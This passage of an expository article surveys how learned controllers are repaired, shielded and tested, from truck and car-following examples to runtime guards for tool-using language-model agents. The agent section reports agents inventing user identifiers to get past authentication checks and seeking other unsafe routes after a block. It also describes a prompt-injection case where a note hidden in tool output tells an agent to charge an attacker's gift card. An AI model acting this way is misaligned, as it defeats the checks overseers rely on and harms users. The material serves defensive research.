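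| Restart from | Positions left | Speed | Safe moves needed | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | no |
| Step 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | no |
| Step 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | no |
| Step 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | no |
| Step 1 | 14 | 4 | 5 | yes |

The resulting constraint on the policy is that a truck at speed 4 with 14 positions left must keep its speed or brake. The constraint also covers the moves that follow, because a truck that kept its speed and then accelerated with ten positions left would still pass the end. ReachECO can record the four hopeless states so that later searches stop when they reach one.

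In the actual method, each entry is a box of states instead of a single state. An action may lead from one box to several others, and all of them need a safe continuation. Two constraints can also require different actions in the same part of the state space. A constraint solver therefore looks for a policy that satisfies all the constraints and stays close to the original. If it finds none, the search goes back another step. The new policy's actions lead to new states, so ReachECO then repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step affected.

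Kresse and colleagues prove that any policy ReachECO reports as safe is safe under the model for the time span it reports. They also prove that the procedure always stops, with either a repaired policy or "unknown". If the procedure tries every action and some policy of the same form can pass the proof, it will find one, provided the constraint solver never stops too early. However, they call exhaustive search "largely aspirational", so in practice the method usually tries only a few promising actions. A bad selection of actions can make the search fail but can't produce a false proof.

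ReachECO does not repair ordinary ReLU networks. It works on learned controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and use one action in each. Kresse and colleagues tested controllers built from small lookup tables, which allow a patch to change the action in chosen cells and leave the rest exactly as they were. They repaired controllers for three tasks:

- **Cruise control.** ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. Even without being told which states make a crash unavoidable, it took 19 seconds on average, using full braking as the only alternative action. The car in front always drives at a constant speed, so the proof would not cover a driver who brakes.
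- **Spacecraft docking.** ReachECO proved three controllers safe until they docked, in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes, one needed changes in 5 cells and one in 3,309, which was less than 0.001 per cent of its cells. These were new controllers, not the network from the competition that other tools had struggled to verify.
- **Driving a simple car.** The original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the proof failed after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded.

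The driving controller may have been safe before the repair. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the repair had removed rare failures or only made the policy pass a verifier whose bounds were too loose. An unnecessary change is acceptable if the policy still performs well, but a successful repair doesn't prove that the original policy was dangerous.

Retraining can also lead to a proof. When Kresse and colleagues gave the methods the exact set of states from which a crash was unavoidable, retraining an ordinary ReLU network for cruise control on its failures succeeded after an average of 1,760 seconds. Retraining lookup-table controllers took 25 seconds but changed 97 per cent of their behaviour, by the researchers' measure, compared with 8 per cent for ReachECO. The researchers also patched a ReLU network locally, but could not prove it safe because the verifier did not support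 the patched network's structure.

### Designing a controller for a proof

A developer can also take steps before training starts to make a controller easier to verify. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) began with an existing network for spacecraft docking with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow and found many real counterexamples. In one, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its target for many steps before turning round.

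They cut each hidden layer to 20 neurons, switched to ReLUs and removed two inputs, the current speed and the speed limit. They also changed the reward to encourage a more direct approach and started training runs within 5 m of the target instead of 150 m. For the new controller, they proved that from every state in a chosen region, within some number of steps, either the distance to the target or the speed falls by at least a fixed amount. They measured distance and speed by adding the sizes of their horizontal and vertical parts. The proof split the region into 71 pieces, needed at most 12 steps in any of them, and took 72 minutes for the hardest piece.

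The spacecraft must therefore eventually get closer to the target, because its speed cannot fall forever, but this does not guarantee docking. Suppose the spacecraft alternates between being 5 m away at 0.1 m/s and 4 m away at 0.2 m/s. Either the distance or the speed falls at every step, but the spacecraft never arrives.

Mandal and colleagues report a stronger result from training the controller together with a second network that acts as its certificate. This certificate combines a barrier function with a Lyapunov function. Its value $V$ must meet four conditions, for some numbers $\alpha > \beta \ge \gamma$ and $\epsilon > 0$:

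- $V$ is at most $\beta$ in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $\alpha$ in every bad state.
- $V$ is never below $\gamma$.
- Whenever $V$ is at most $\beta$ and the spacecraft has not reached the goal, the next step lowers $V$ by at least $\epsilon$.

If $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the spacecraft starts with a value of at most 1, and the value falls by at least 0.01 per step until the spacecraft reaches the goal. The spacecraft therefore never enters a bad state, where the value is at least 2. It must also reach the goal within 100 steps, or the value would fall below 0. For the docking task, retraining on the verifier's counterexamples eventually produced a proof of both safety and arrival. Mandal and colleagues had also tried several forms of reachability analysis, which failed.

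### Training on the verifier's counterexamples

König and colleagues' VESPA also uses counterexamples for training, but it works with decision trees and needs no separate certificate. The trees learn by trial and error instead of copying a network. When a proof fails, VESPA traces the violating states back to earlier ones, where the policy may still have time to avoid the failure. It starts half of the new training runs from those earlier states and the rest from the usual ones, then checks the retrained tree.

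To find out whether the counterexamples helped, König and colleagues ran the same loop with only the usual starting states:

| Task | Before retraining | Without counterexamples | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley: runs ending in a full proof | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Balancing a pole: average steps proved safe, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |

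In the valley task, the car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to get out. The proofs show that it gets out within 200 steps from every permitted starting position, so they concern reaching a goal rather than avoiding bad states. Counterexamples helped, but training for longer and checking each new policy produced most of the improvement without them.

No run produced a safety proof for all 200 steps of the pole task. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, so some of the final policies may be safe for longer than the table shows. Unlike ReachECO's patches, retraining does not guarantee that a particular failure will disappear. VESPA therefore rejects a new policy if its proof covers less than the old one's.

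### What do the changes cost?

A policy can be made easier to prove safe without becoming worse at its task. The cruise controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair, and the docking controllers scored as well as before or slightly better. In König and colleagues' valley task, the average score rose from 84 to 92. These policies had failures to correct, so the results do not show that a policy that was already safe and capable could be changed without performing worse.

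In the pole task, the average score fell from 496 to 423 after retraining with counterexamples and to 477 after retraining without them. König and colleagues think the score probably fell because the retraining runs stopped after 200 steps, while the score covers up to 500. If so, longer retraining runs might avoid much of the loss, but a proof over the longer period would need even more memory.

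Performance scores can also fail to reflect everything given up to get a proof. Mandal and colleagues made their docking problem easier by training from much closer to the target, and they had not finished extending the method to longer distances. A high score on the easier task would not show that the controller can replace the original one.

### Large networks and camera images

None of these studies proves a large network safe or handles raw camera images. König and colleagues' tasks have states of two and four numbers, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more dimensions the most important challenge ahead. Controllers of the kind they repair have learned to control a simulated humanoid, but Kresse and colleagues have not shown that ReachECO can repair a humanoid controller. Marzari and colleagues list transformers as an open problem, partly because they use operations that break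 the piecewise-linear structure many verifiers depend on.

Copying helps with large networks because the verifier only has to analyse the copy. In principle, the original could be any size, as long as a much smaller policy can do the same job from a manageable set of inputs. Images rarely provide such inputs. When Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played Atari Pong, they gave the tree the positions of objects instead of pixels. They considered this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need a model of how those objects move anyway. But if a robot had to get those positions from a camera, the proof would have to assume they were accurate, as with the measured gap in the car-following task.

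## Can a verified guard make an unverified policy safe to use?

A developer can also leave the policy as it is and restrict what it can do. A guard checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm. If every action that passes the check is acceptable, the policy only chooses among acceptable options. This is the first of the two uses Parnas allows for a heuristic. The proof then concerns the guard and a model of the surroundings. Since it doesn't require analysing the policy, the policy can be a network of any size, even if it trained badly.

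The filter that removes illegal moves in Zhou and Riis's Nim program is a simple guard of this kind, but physical systems have no ready-made list of acceptable actions.

### Shielding

One way to get the list is to compute it in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat safety as a game between the system, which picks actions, and its environment, which picks what happens next. The system wins if it never enters a bad state. A program finds the winning states by working backwards, much as one builds a chess tablebase:

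1. Start with all the states that are not bad.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead out of the set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

In the truck problem, the first round removes the state with speed 2 and no positions left, because even braking takes the truck past the end. The second round removes speed 3 with two positions left, because braking there leads to the state just removed. Later rounds remove speed 4 with five positions left and speed 5 with nine. The truck can always stop in time from the remaining states.

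The resulting guard, called a shield, allows an action only if every possible outcome stays in the set. At speed 4 with 14 positions left, it would block the acceleration that doomed the truck and allow the other two actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate shielding with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore stops the policy from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. Within these limits, the policy can learn whichever schedule uses the least energy.

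A shield can act before the policy, giving it a list of safe actions, or after it, correcting only the unsafe actions it chooses. A shield that acts after the policy can also let it rank its preferred actions, then pick the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and that it blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation.

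The proof covers only environments that fit the model. If the environment does something the model excludes, the construction counts the game as won by the system. This is mathematically reasonable, since no shield can plan for events outside its model, but the guarantee no longer holds from then on.

The tank's game has only 602 states. For larger problems, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids computing the whole set. Its shield uses the time between two decisions to analyse the actions available at the next one, so it only has to deal with states the system reaches. If other agents are nearby, it has to consider all their possible movements.

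Shields can also limit the probability of an unsafe outcome when chance makes complete safety impossible. In one test world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent must cross slippery tiles beside lava and slips sideways with probability 0.1. The paper's shielding tool computes the lowest achievable probability of ending up in the lava.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex design needs less computation. An unverified controller runs the system most of the time, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the verified controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller can't keep it safe. Engineers often call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance.

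For the truck, the simple controller could be "always brake". Before each step, the monitor checks that the truck could still stop in time after the proposed action. This blocks exactly the same actions as the shield, because braking is the truck's best way to avoid the end of the line. In other systems, the simple controller may be less capable. If a car could steer round an obstacle but its fallback only braked, the monitor would have to take over earlier than a shield that also considered steering.

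Wang and colleagues describe a general form of guard that consists of a fallback policy, a monitor and a rule for intervening. Switching to the fallback only at the edge of the safe set keeps the learned policy in control for as long as possible. But if that policy keeps driving the system towards the edge, the system may switch back and forth between the two controllers and move erratically. The guard can instead replace the proposed action with the closest one that satisfies a barrier-function condition. If a car's policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and the condition allows no more than 0.5 m/s², the guard sends 0.5 m/s² instead of braking hard.

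### Checking each answer

A certifying algorithm returns evidence with every answer, and a much simpler program checks the evidence. Suppose a program claims that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. It also returns the numbers −1 and 3, because

$$84 \times (-1) + 30 \times 3 = 6$$

The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. The check does not depend on how the program found −1 and 3, which could be the unverified output of a neural network. Proof-producing network verifiers work on the same principle.

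A policy can supply evidence by submitting a plan with each action. Suppose the truck's policy must propose its next action and the later actions that would bring the truck to a stop. If the truck has 14 positions left and is moving at speed 4, the checker rejects "accelerate, then brake until stopped" because it uses 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 positions. It accepts "keep the same speed, then brake until stopped", which uses 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10.

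After a rejection, the truck carries out the rest of the last plan that passed. Each accepted plan therefore provides the fallback for the next step, and nobody has to compute the safe states in advance. The drawback is that the checker will reject a safe action if the policy proposes it with a bad plan. If the policy plans badly, the truck will keep stopping, but it will not go past the end. When the surroundings are uncertain, the plan has to work for every outcome the model allows, so checking takes more than a simple addition.

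### A guard for the car-following task

For cars, the best-known guard of this kind comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. One of its rules gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

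$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes up to $\rho$ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to $a$ in the meantime, and then brakes at $b$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $B$. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

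Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car responds within 0.5 s, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 6 m/s². The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Travelled at 30 m/s during the response time | 15 m |
| Added by accelerating during the response time | 0.25 m |
| Braking from 31 m/s at 6 m/s² | 80.1 m |
| Subtracted because the front car also travels while braking | 56.25 m |
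| Required gap | 39.1 m |

The guard lets the neural network choose freely while the gap is larger than this. Once the gap is too small, the rear car has $\rho$ seconds to respond and must then brake at $b$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents a collision. The cars cannot collide while the gap is safe, because a gap of zero is never safe for a moving car. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car responds at least as quickly and brakes at least as hard as the formula assumes, so it stops in time. The same argument then applies to the next stretch of the trip.

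This proof does not refer to the network. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that each RSS rule pairs a condition on current values with a response, so a car can ensure its future safety by checking values it can measure now.

The earlier example certificate covered starting gaps of at least 50 m and measurement errors of up to 1 m. A guard that adds 1 m for this error requires a gap of 40.1 m at top speed, so every permitted start passes.

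But if the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the required gap becomes 50.3 m. A rear car that keeps 39.1 m because its proof assumed 8 m/s² is 11.25 m too close. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car accelerates during its response time as the rule allows, the rear car will hit it at about 11.6 m/s (42 km/h), even though the guard worked as designed.

The formula's proof also assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so that the smallest gap occurs either at the start or when both have stopped. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that without this assumption the two cars can collide partway through braking even if they start with the gap the formula requires. For example, if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² behind a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², with the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives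 a required gap of zero. But the rear car gains almost 1.9 m on the lorry before its better brakes take effect, so it would hit the lorry from any smaller gap. Koopman and colleagues add a separate formula for such cases.

In traffic with several lanes, the RSS proof shows only that the car never causes an accident, under a set of rules about who is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this goal over "no collisions" because a car surrounded by others can do nothing to stop them from driving into it. A passenger may care more about whether the car crashes than about who caused the crash.

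### Verified cruise control

*Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) proved a similar result for any number of cars six years before RSS. The proof uses a formal system for machines that combine continuous motion with discrete control decisions. In the model, a car may always brake, and a stopped car may stay stopped. A car may choose any other acceleration within its limits only if the gap to the car ahead is large enough. Rearranging the gap condition gives the same required distance as the RSS formula, 39.1 m for the numbers above.

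In the model, a car may pick any permitted acceleration, so the proof covers every controller that picks only permitted ones, whether a person wrote it or a network learned it.

Loos and colleagues built the proof in stages, starting with two cars in one lane. They extended it to a lane with any number of cars, then to cars that join or leave the lane, and finally to a highway with several lanes. Rules that are safe for each small group can conflict when the groups meet. For instance, a car between two others that are changing lanes might receive one request to speed up and another to slow down. In the verified system, each car only has to keep a safe gap to the car ahead.

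The proof allows sensor readings to arrive at irregular intervals, up to a fixed limit. It also assumes that the road is straight and that a new acceleration takes effect instantly, though real brakes take time to respond.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) used proofs of this kind to limit a policy while it was learning. According to an abstract for Platzer's talk of the same title, the proof applies if the learner keeps to the verified choices and its observations match the model. A monitor checks the second condition while the system runs.

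If the observations stop matching the model, the learner stops optimizing for efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model covers. This is sensible, but the original proof does not guarantee that it will work, because the proof depends on the model that has just failed. Fulton and Platzer tested several versions of the approach on a simple model of adaptive cruise control and found that it kept the performance benefits of learning.

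### What the guarantee depends on

The model has to be right about everything the guard relies on. For a car, this includes how hard other cars can brake, and no single braking figure is certain to hold on every road. Koopman and colleagues note that most cars are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but that some cars on public roads probably can, perhaps because their owners have fitted better tyres. The rear car may also brake less well than expected if its brakes are hot, wet or worn, if the road slopes downhill, or if it is turning and using some of its tyres' grip to do so.

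One proposal is to divide driving conditions into small, strictly bounded regions and prove the car safe in each. A dry, flat road would have different braking values from an icy hill. The proof in each region stays exact, and the uncertainty moves to whether the car has correctly identified its region. This makes the problem clearer but does not remove it, since a car that mistakes ice for wet tarmac will use the wrong proof.

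The response time in the formula has to include sensing, computing and braking delay. If it rises from 0.5 s to 1 s, the required gap grows from 39.1 m to 60.1 m. When cars get their information by radio, engineers also have to decide how long a controller may wait for an update. Loos, Witmer and colleagues explain in *Efficiency analysis of formally verified adaptive cruise controllers* (2013) that a longer wait makes an update more likely to arrive but lowers the acceleration that the controller can safely use.

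Every state the guard permits must also have a working fallback. A car can brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback might be a steady turn that needs its own proof. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one safe action while the model holds. Other guards lack this property. The guard in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) learns from past disasters which actions to avoid, and it hands control to a default policy when it classifies every action as unsafe. There is then no reason to expect the default to prevent harm.

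Finally, the guard must check every action that could cause harm. A guard that controls only the accelerator and brakes cannot stop a policy from steering into the next lane. Engineers can list the ways a policy controls a car and put a check on each. This is harder for a software agent, which could cause harm through a file, a shell command or a message that persuades someone else to act.

### What a guard costs

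A guard can always be made stricter, but strictness reduces what the system can do. The figures below apply the RSS formula to an endless line of cars, each 5 m long and travelling at 30 m/s with exactly the required gap:

| Assumption | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 39.1 m | 2,450 |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 50.3 m | 1,950 |
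| Front car can stop instantly | 95.3 m | 1,080 |

Under the last assumption, the model would be right about every car's brakes, but the road would carry less than half the traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set reasonable values for these numbers. Manufacturers would then know which assumptions they may rely on, although a car could still brake harder than the set value.

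Koopman and colleagues add that people probably wouldn't want to use a car that always kept a gap chosen for the worst conditions. Other drivers may also cut into large gaps, and each car that does leaves the guard with a smaller gap.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* warns that a strict shield may also stop the policy from exploring during training, and so from finding the best behaviour. The problem gets worse if the shield's model is learned from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield as new data come in, but the policy can collect data about doubtful actions only by trying them. The paper's experiments therefore have to trade safety against exploration.

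### Policies that come to rely on the guard

A policy trained behind a guard may never learn to be safe without it. Suppose the guard replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. If the unsafe action is credited with the reward the safe one earned, training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing it again. A truck policy could propose "accelerate" at every step, leave all the braking to the guard, and score as well as a policy that brakes by itself.

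The training program can penalize the unsafe proposal instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the final policy will never choose an unsafe action. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

Using an unverified policy with a verified guard is acceptable if the certificate names the two together as the system in use. Removing the guard later because the record shows no accidents is dangerous, since the guard was in place when that record was set. A policy that relies heavily on its guard also spends more time at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the model matters most. A low accident rate with frequent interventions is therefore less reassuring than the same rate with few interventions.

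### Guards for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts mainly through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to send an email, refund an order or change a file. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the software around the model should enforce safety when the agent makes these calls, because training alone is not enough for agents that can change things. Ng, Han and colleagues counted paper titles at three large machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025 and found about 8 to 12 times as many on safety during training as on safety in use.

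According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most guards that ship with agents are simple rules about the pending call. A rule might block payments above a certain amount or ask the user before any deletion. Such a rule is easy to check, but an agent could get round a limit of £100 by making ten payments of £99.

Newer guards therefore check the history of the run. *VIGIL* (2026) lets developers write rules about the order of events and turns each decision into one query for a constraint solver. If the run has broken a rule, the solver's answer also identifies the call responsible. Other systems keep untrusted text away from the agent's decisions. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, CaMeL (2025), which separates the trusted instructions that determine the agent's actions from the untrusted data it reads, and restricts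 where that data can go.

LeanGuard itself is the clearest example of a guard for agents with a formal proof. Its developers write the rules in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks proofs. The guard allows a tool call only if all of these hold:

- At least one rule permits this kind of call.
- The call meets every requirement that applies to it.
- No rule forbids it.
- The guard could evaluate all the rules without an error or missing data.

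Suppose a customer wants to exchange an item, and a note hidden in a tool's output tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange. The note could claim that the customer has already agreed, but the guard does not use text from tool outputs as evidence. It uses the shop's own records and a separate confirmation screen.

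Sankar and colleagues proved that the guard's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules. They tested it with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service in shops, airlines and telecoms, and on DTap, which tests agents against attackers. On τ²-bench, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and guarded agents carried out none. The table shows the other main results when the guard also told the agent which rule it had broken:

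| Measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The drop in completed tasks is small enough to be chance on τ²-bench but not on DTap. The DTap guard let agents read records but not change them, so many harmless tasks that required changes failed along with the attacks. DTap's telecom tasks rarely require changes, and there the guard cut successful direct attacks from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent while agents completed as many harmless tasks as before. The attack figures for the other areas are weak evidence of how well a guard would work if it had to allow legitimate changes.

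An agent whose action is blocked still has to find a better one. When the guard gave no reason for a refusal, one of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls that covered only 141 different actions. Explaining the broken rule reduced the repetition. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports more worrying behavior, with models inventing user identifiers to get past authentication checks or finding another unsafe route after a block. It concludes that a guard can stop unsafe actions without ensuring that the agent completes its task safely.

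Sankar and colleagues also built a repair tool that works like a certifying algorithm. It searches for a small change to a blocked call and returns the changed call only with a proof that the rules allow it. In a replay of earlier runs, it repaired 88 of the 252 calls that the guard had blocked because of a wrong value, usually in about two milliseconds. The tool does not yet run inside the live guard, so nobody knows how agents would respond to its suggestions.

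### How far the agent proofs reach

LeanGuard's proof depends on the same kind of conditions as the proof for the car. The records LeanGuard consults must be accurate, and every call that matters must go through it. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop the agent from telling the user something harmful. Attacks of this kind still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of customer-service and travel runs with the guard, compared with 41.0 per cent without it. Some medical attacks needed only a false diagnosis in the agent's reply to succeed.

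The rules may also fail to capture what the business wanted. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the parts of each written policy that a check on tool calls could enforce. They drafted the rules with a language model and corrected them by hand. The largest of the five tested models judged every run, including its own, and still found policy violations in 6.5 per cent of guarded τ²-bench runs, down from 9.7 per cent. Some of those verdicts were the judge's mistakes. Others concerned requirements that the formal rules left out, or confirmations that the simulated customer screen had recorded wrongly. The proof assumes that the rules and records are correct, so it could not catch any of these errors.

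A guard that can only block calls is also limited in what it can enforce. *VIGIL* builds on Fred Schneider's result that a monitor which watches a run and stops it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can prevent a second refund on the same order, but it cannot make an agent issue the first one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied such monitors to existing security benchmarks and found that their usefulness depended as much on what the logs recorded as on how expressive the rules were. For example, a rule against sending data from untrusted websites cannot be enforced if the log does not record where the data came from.

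### Guards that are themselves heuristics

Many guards for agents are learned classifiers. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that do repetitive office tasks on a computer. Before each action that changes something, a vision-language model classifies from the screen whether the action should run now. The guard blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold, which the developers set using a collection of examples. A lower threshold blocks more wrong actions but also more correct ones.

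This guard is useful where nobody can write an exact rule, for example to decide whether a pop-up window has made the next click risky. But it is a heuristic, because no proof connects its answers to a specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* similarly notes that checks by language models are easy to apply but not formally sound.

Adding one heuristic to another can still reduce accidents. If a policy proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions and a classifier catches 99 per cent of these actions, harm occurs once in 100,000 decisions. This holds only if the classifier catches this policy's errors as reliably as it caught the errors in its tests. If the policy and the classifier are similar models looking at the same screen, the same misleading image may fool both. An attacker can also search for inputs that the classifier misses, as the trained opponents did with KataGo.

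A formal rule can contain a heuristic too. "Never email a confidential document to an outside address" is exact only if something can decide which documents are confidential, and that is often a classifier. A monitor can enforce the rule perfectly on the classifier's answers and still let through a confidential document that the classifier missed. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) explicitly uses "certified" only relative to fixed tests of this kind, or for a limit on risk under stated assumptions about probability, and not for safety in general.

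If a formal guard makes the final decision and the classifier can only block additional actions, the classifier's mistakes may stop useful work but cannot weaken the formal guarantee. But when the formal rules rely on a permission that the classifier can grant, a single mistake can let a harmful action through.

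## What can testing and statistics establish without a proof?

Even without a proof, anyone can run a heuristic guard or an unverified policy many times and count the failures. If the runs are a fair sample of the conditions of actual use, the count gives a statistical upper bound on the failure rate.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce such a record, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for $p$:

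$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean runs, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The confidence level describes the test rather than the policy, and means that a policy that fails more often than this would pass less than one time in twenty. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound rises to about 0.46 per cent.

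| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the network, which is the main attraction of testing. In the last row, however, ruling out a failure rate of one per billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 342,000 years. A single failure during testing raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If the developers then repair the policy, the count restarts from zero because the repaired policy is a new one.

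### The case against testing for very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with probability at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

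Reliability growth models use the trend in failures during debugging to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Even for the most favourable of the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take 45,000 years.

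Redundant programs reduce the testing needed only if they are known to fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the system follows the majority, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions fail in the same hour only about three times in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. Showing that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that a single program almost never fails.

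Similar requirements, for fewer than one failure in a billion hours or in a billion cycles, prompted Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The 1993 paper warns that such requirements often lie near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often demonstrating that a system meets them than meeting them. Butler and Finelli quote Littlewood as writing that even if a system had become that reliable, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time".

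None of this shows that very reliable software is impossible, only that a clean test record can't be the main evidence for it.

### Simulation, prior evidence and rare events

A simulator can run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program taking one input a day could reach their target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They did not think this helped much, because flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second, and programs that take inputs less often usually need longer to process each one. Large computing clusters have since weakened that objection. With 10,000 simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, 3 billion hours of simulated operation take 125 days.

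However, the resulting bound applies to the simulator. Extending it to real roads requires showing that failures missing from the simulator are also rarer than one in a billion hours, which takes evidence from real roads.

Prior evidence can shorten the test too. Suppose engineers have proved parts of a system correct and inspected the rest. They are 90 per cent sure that it contains no fault, and they think any fault would cause a failure about once in a million hours. After 5 million hours without a failure, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to about 0.07 per cent. The expected failure rate is then below one in a billion per hour, and the test has taken 1/600 of the usual time.

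This depends heavily on what the engineers believed at the start. If a fault would cause a failure only once in 5 million hours, the same record leaves a 4 per cent probability of a fault and an expected rate of about eight failures in a billion hours. The record justifies even less confidence when there is no prior evidence. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible should, after $n$ hours without a failure, expect only an even chance of another $n$ failure-free hours.

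Rare-event sampling concentrates the tests on dangerous situations and corrects for how rarely they occur. Suppose the car in front brakes hard on one trip in 10,000. If a policy handles 3,000 such trips without a crash, its crash rate on them is below about 0.1 per cent, so hard braking causes fewer than one crash in 10 million trips overall. Establishing the same limit from ordinary driving would take 30 million trips.

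This method reduces the testing needed, but the tester has to know how common hard braking is, and the calculation leaves out every other cause of a crash. Leaving out those causes is risky with learned policies because they can fail where people expect no difficulty, as Stockfish's network did in endgame positions that human players find easy.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies the same arithmetic to whole runs of a closed loop. The tester writes a specification precise enough for a program to judge a recorded run. The program then draws starting states and disturbances at random, runs the policy from each and checks the results. With no violations in at least

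$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

runs, the tester has confidence $1-\delta$ that the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) calls guarantees of this kind "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to $\varepsilon$.

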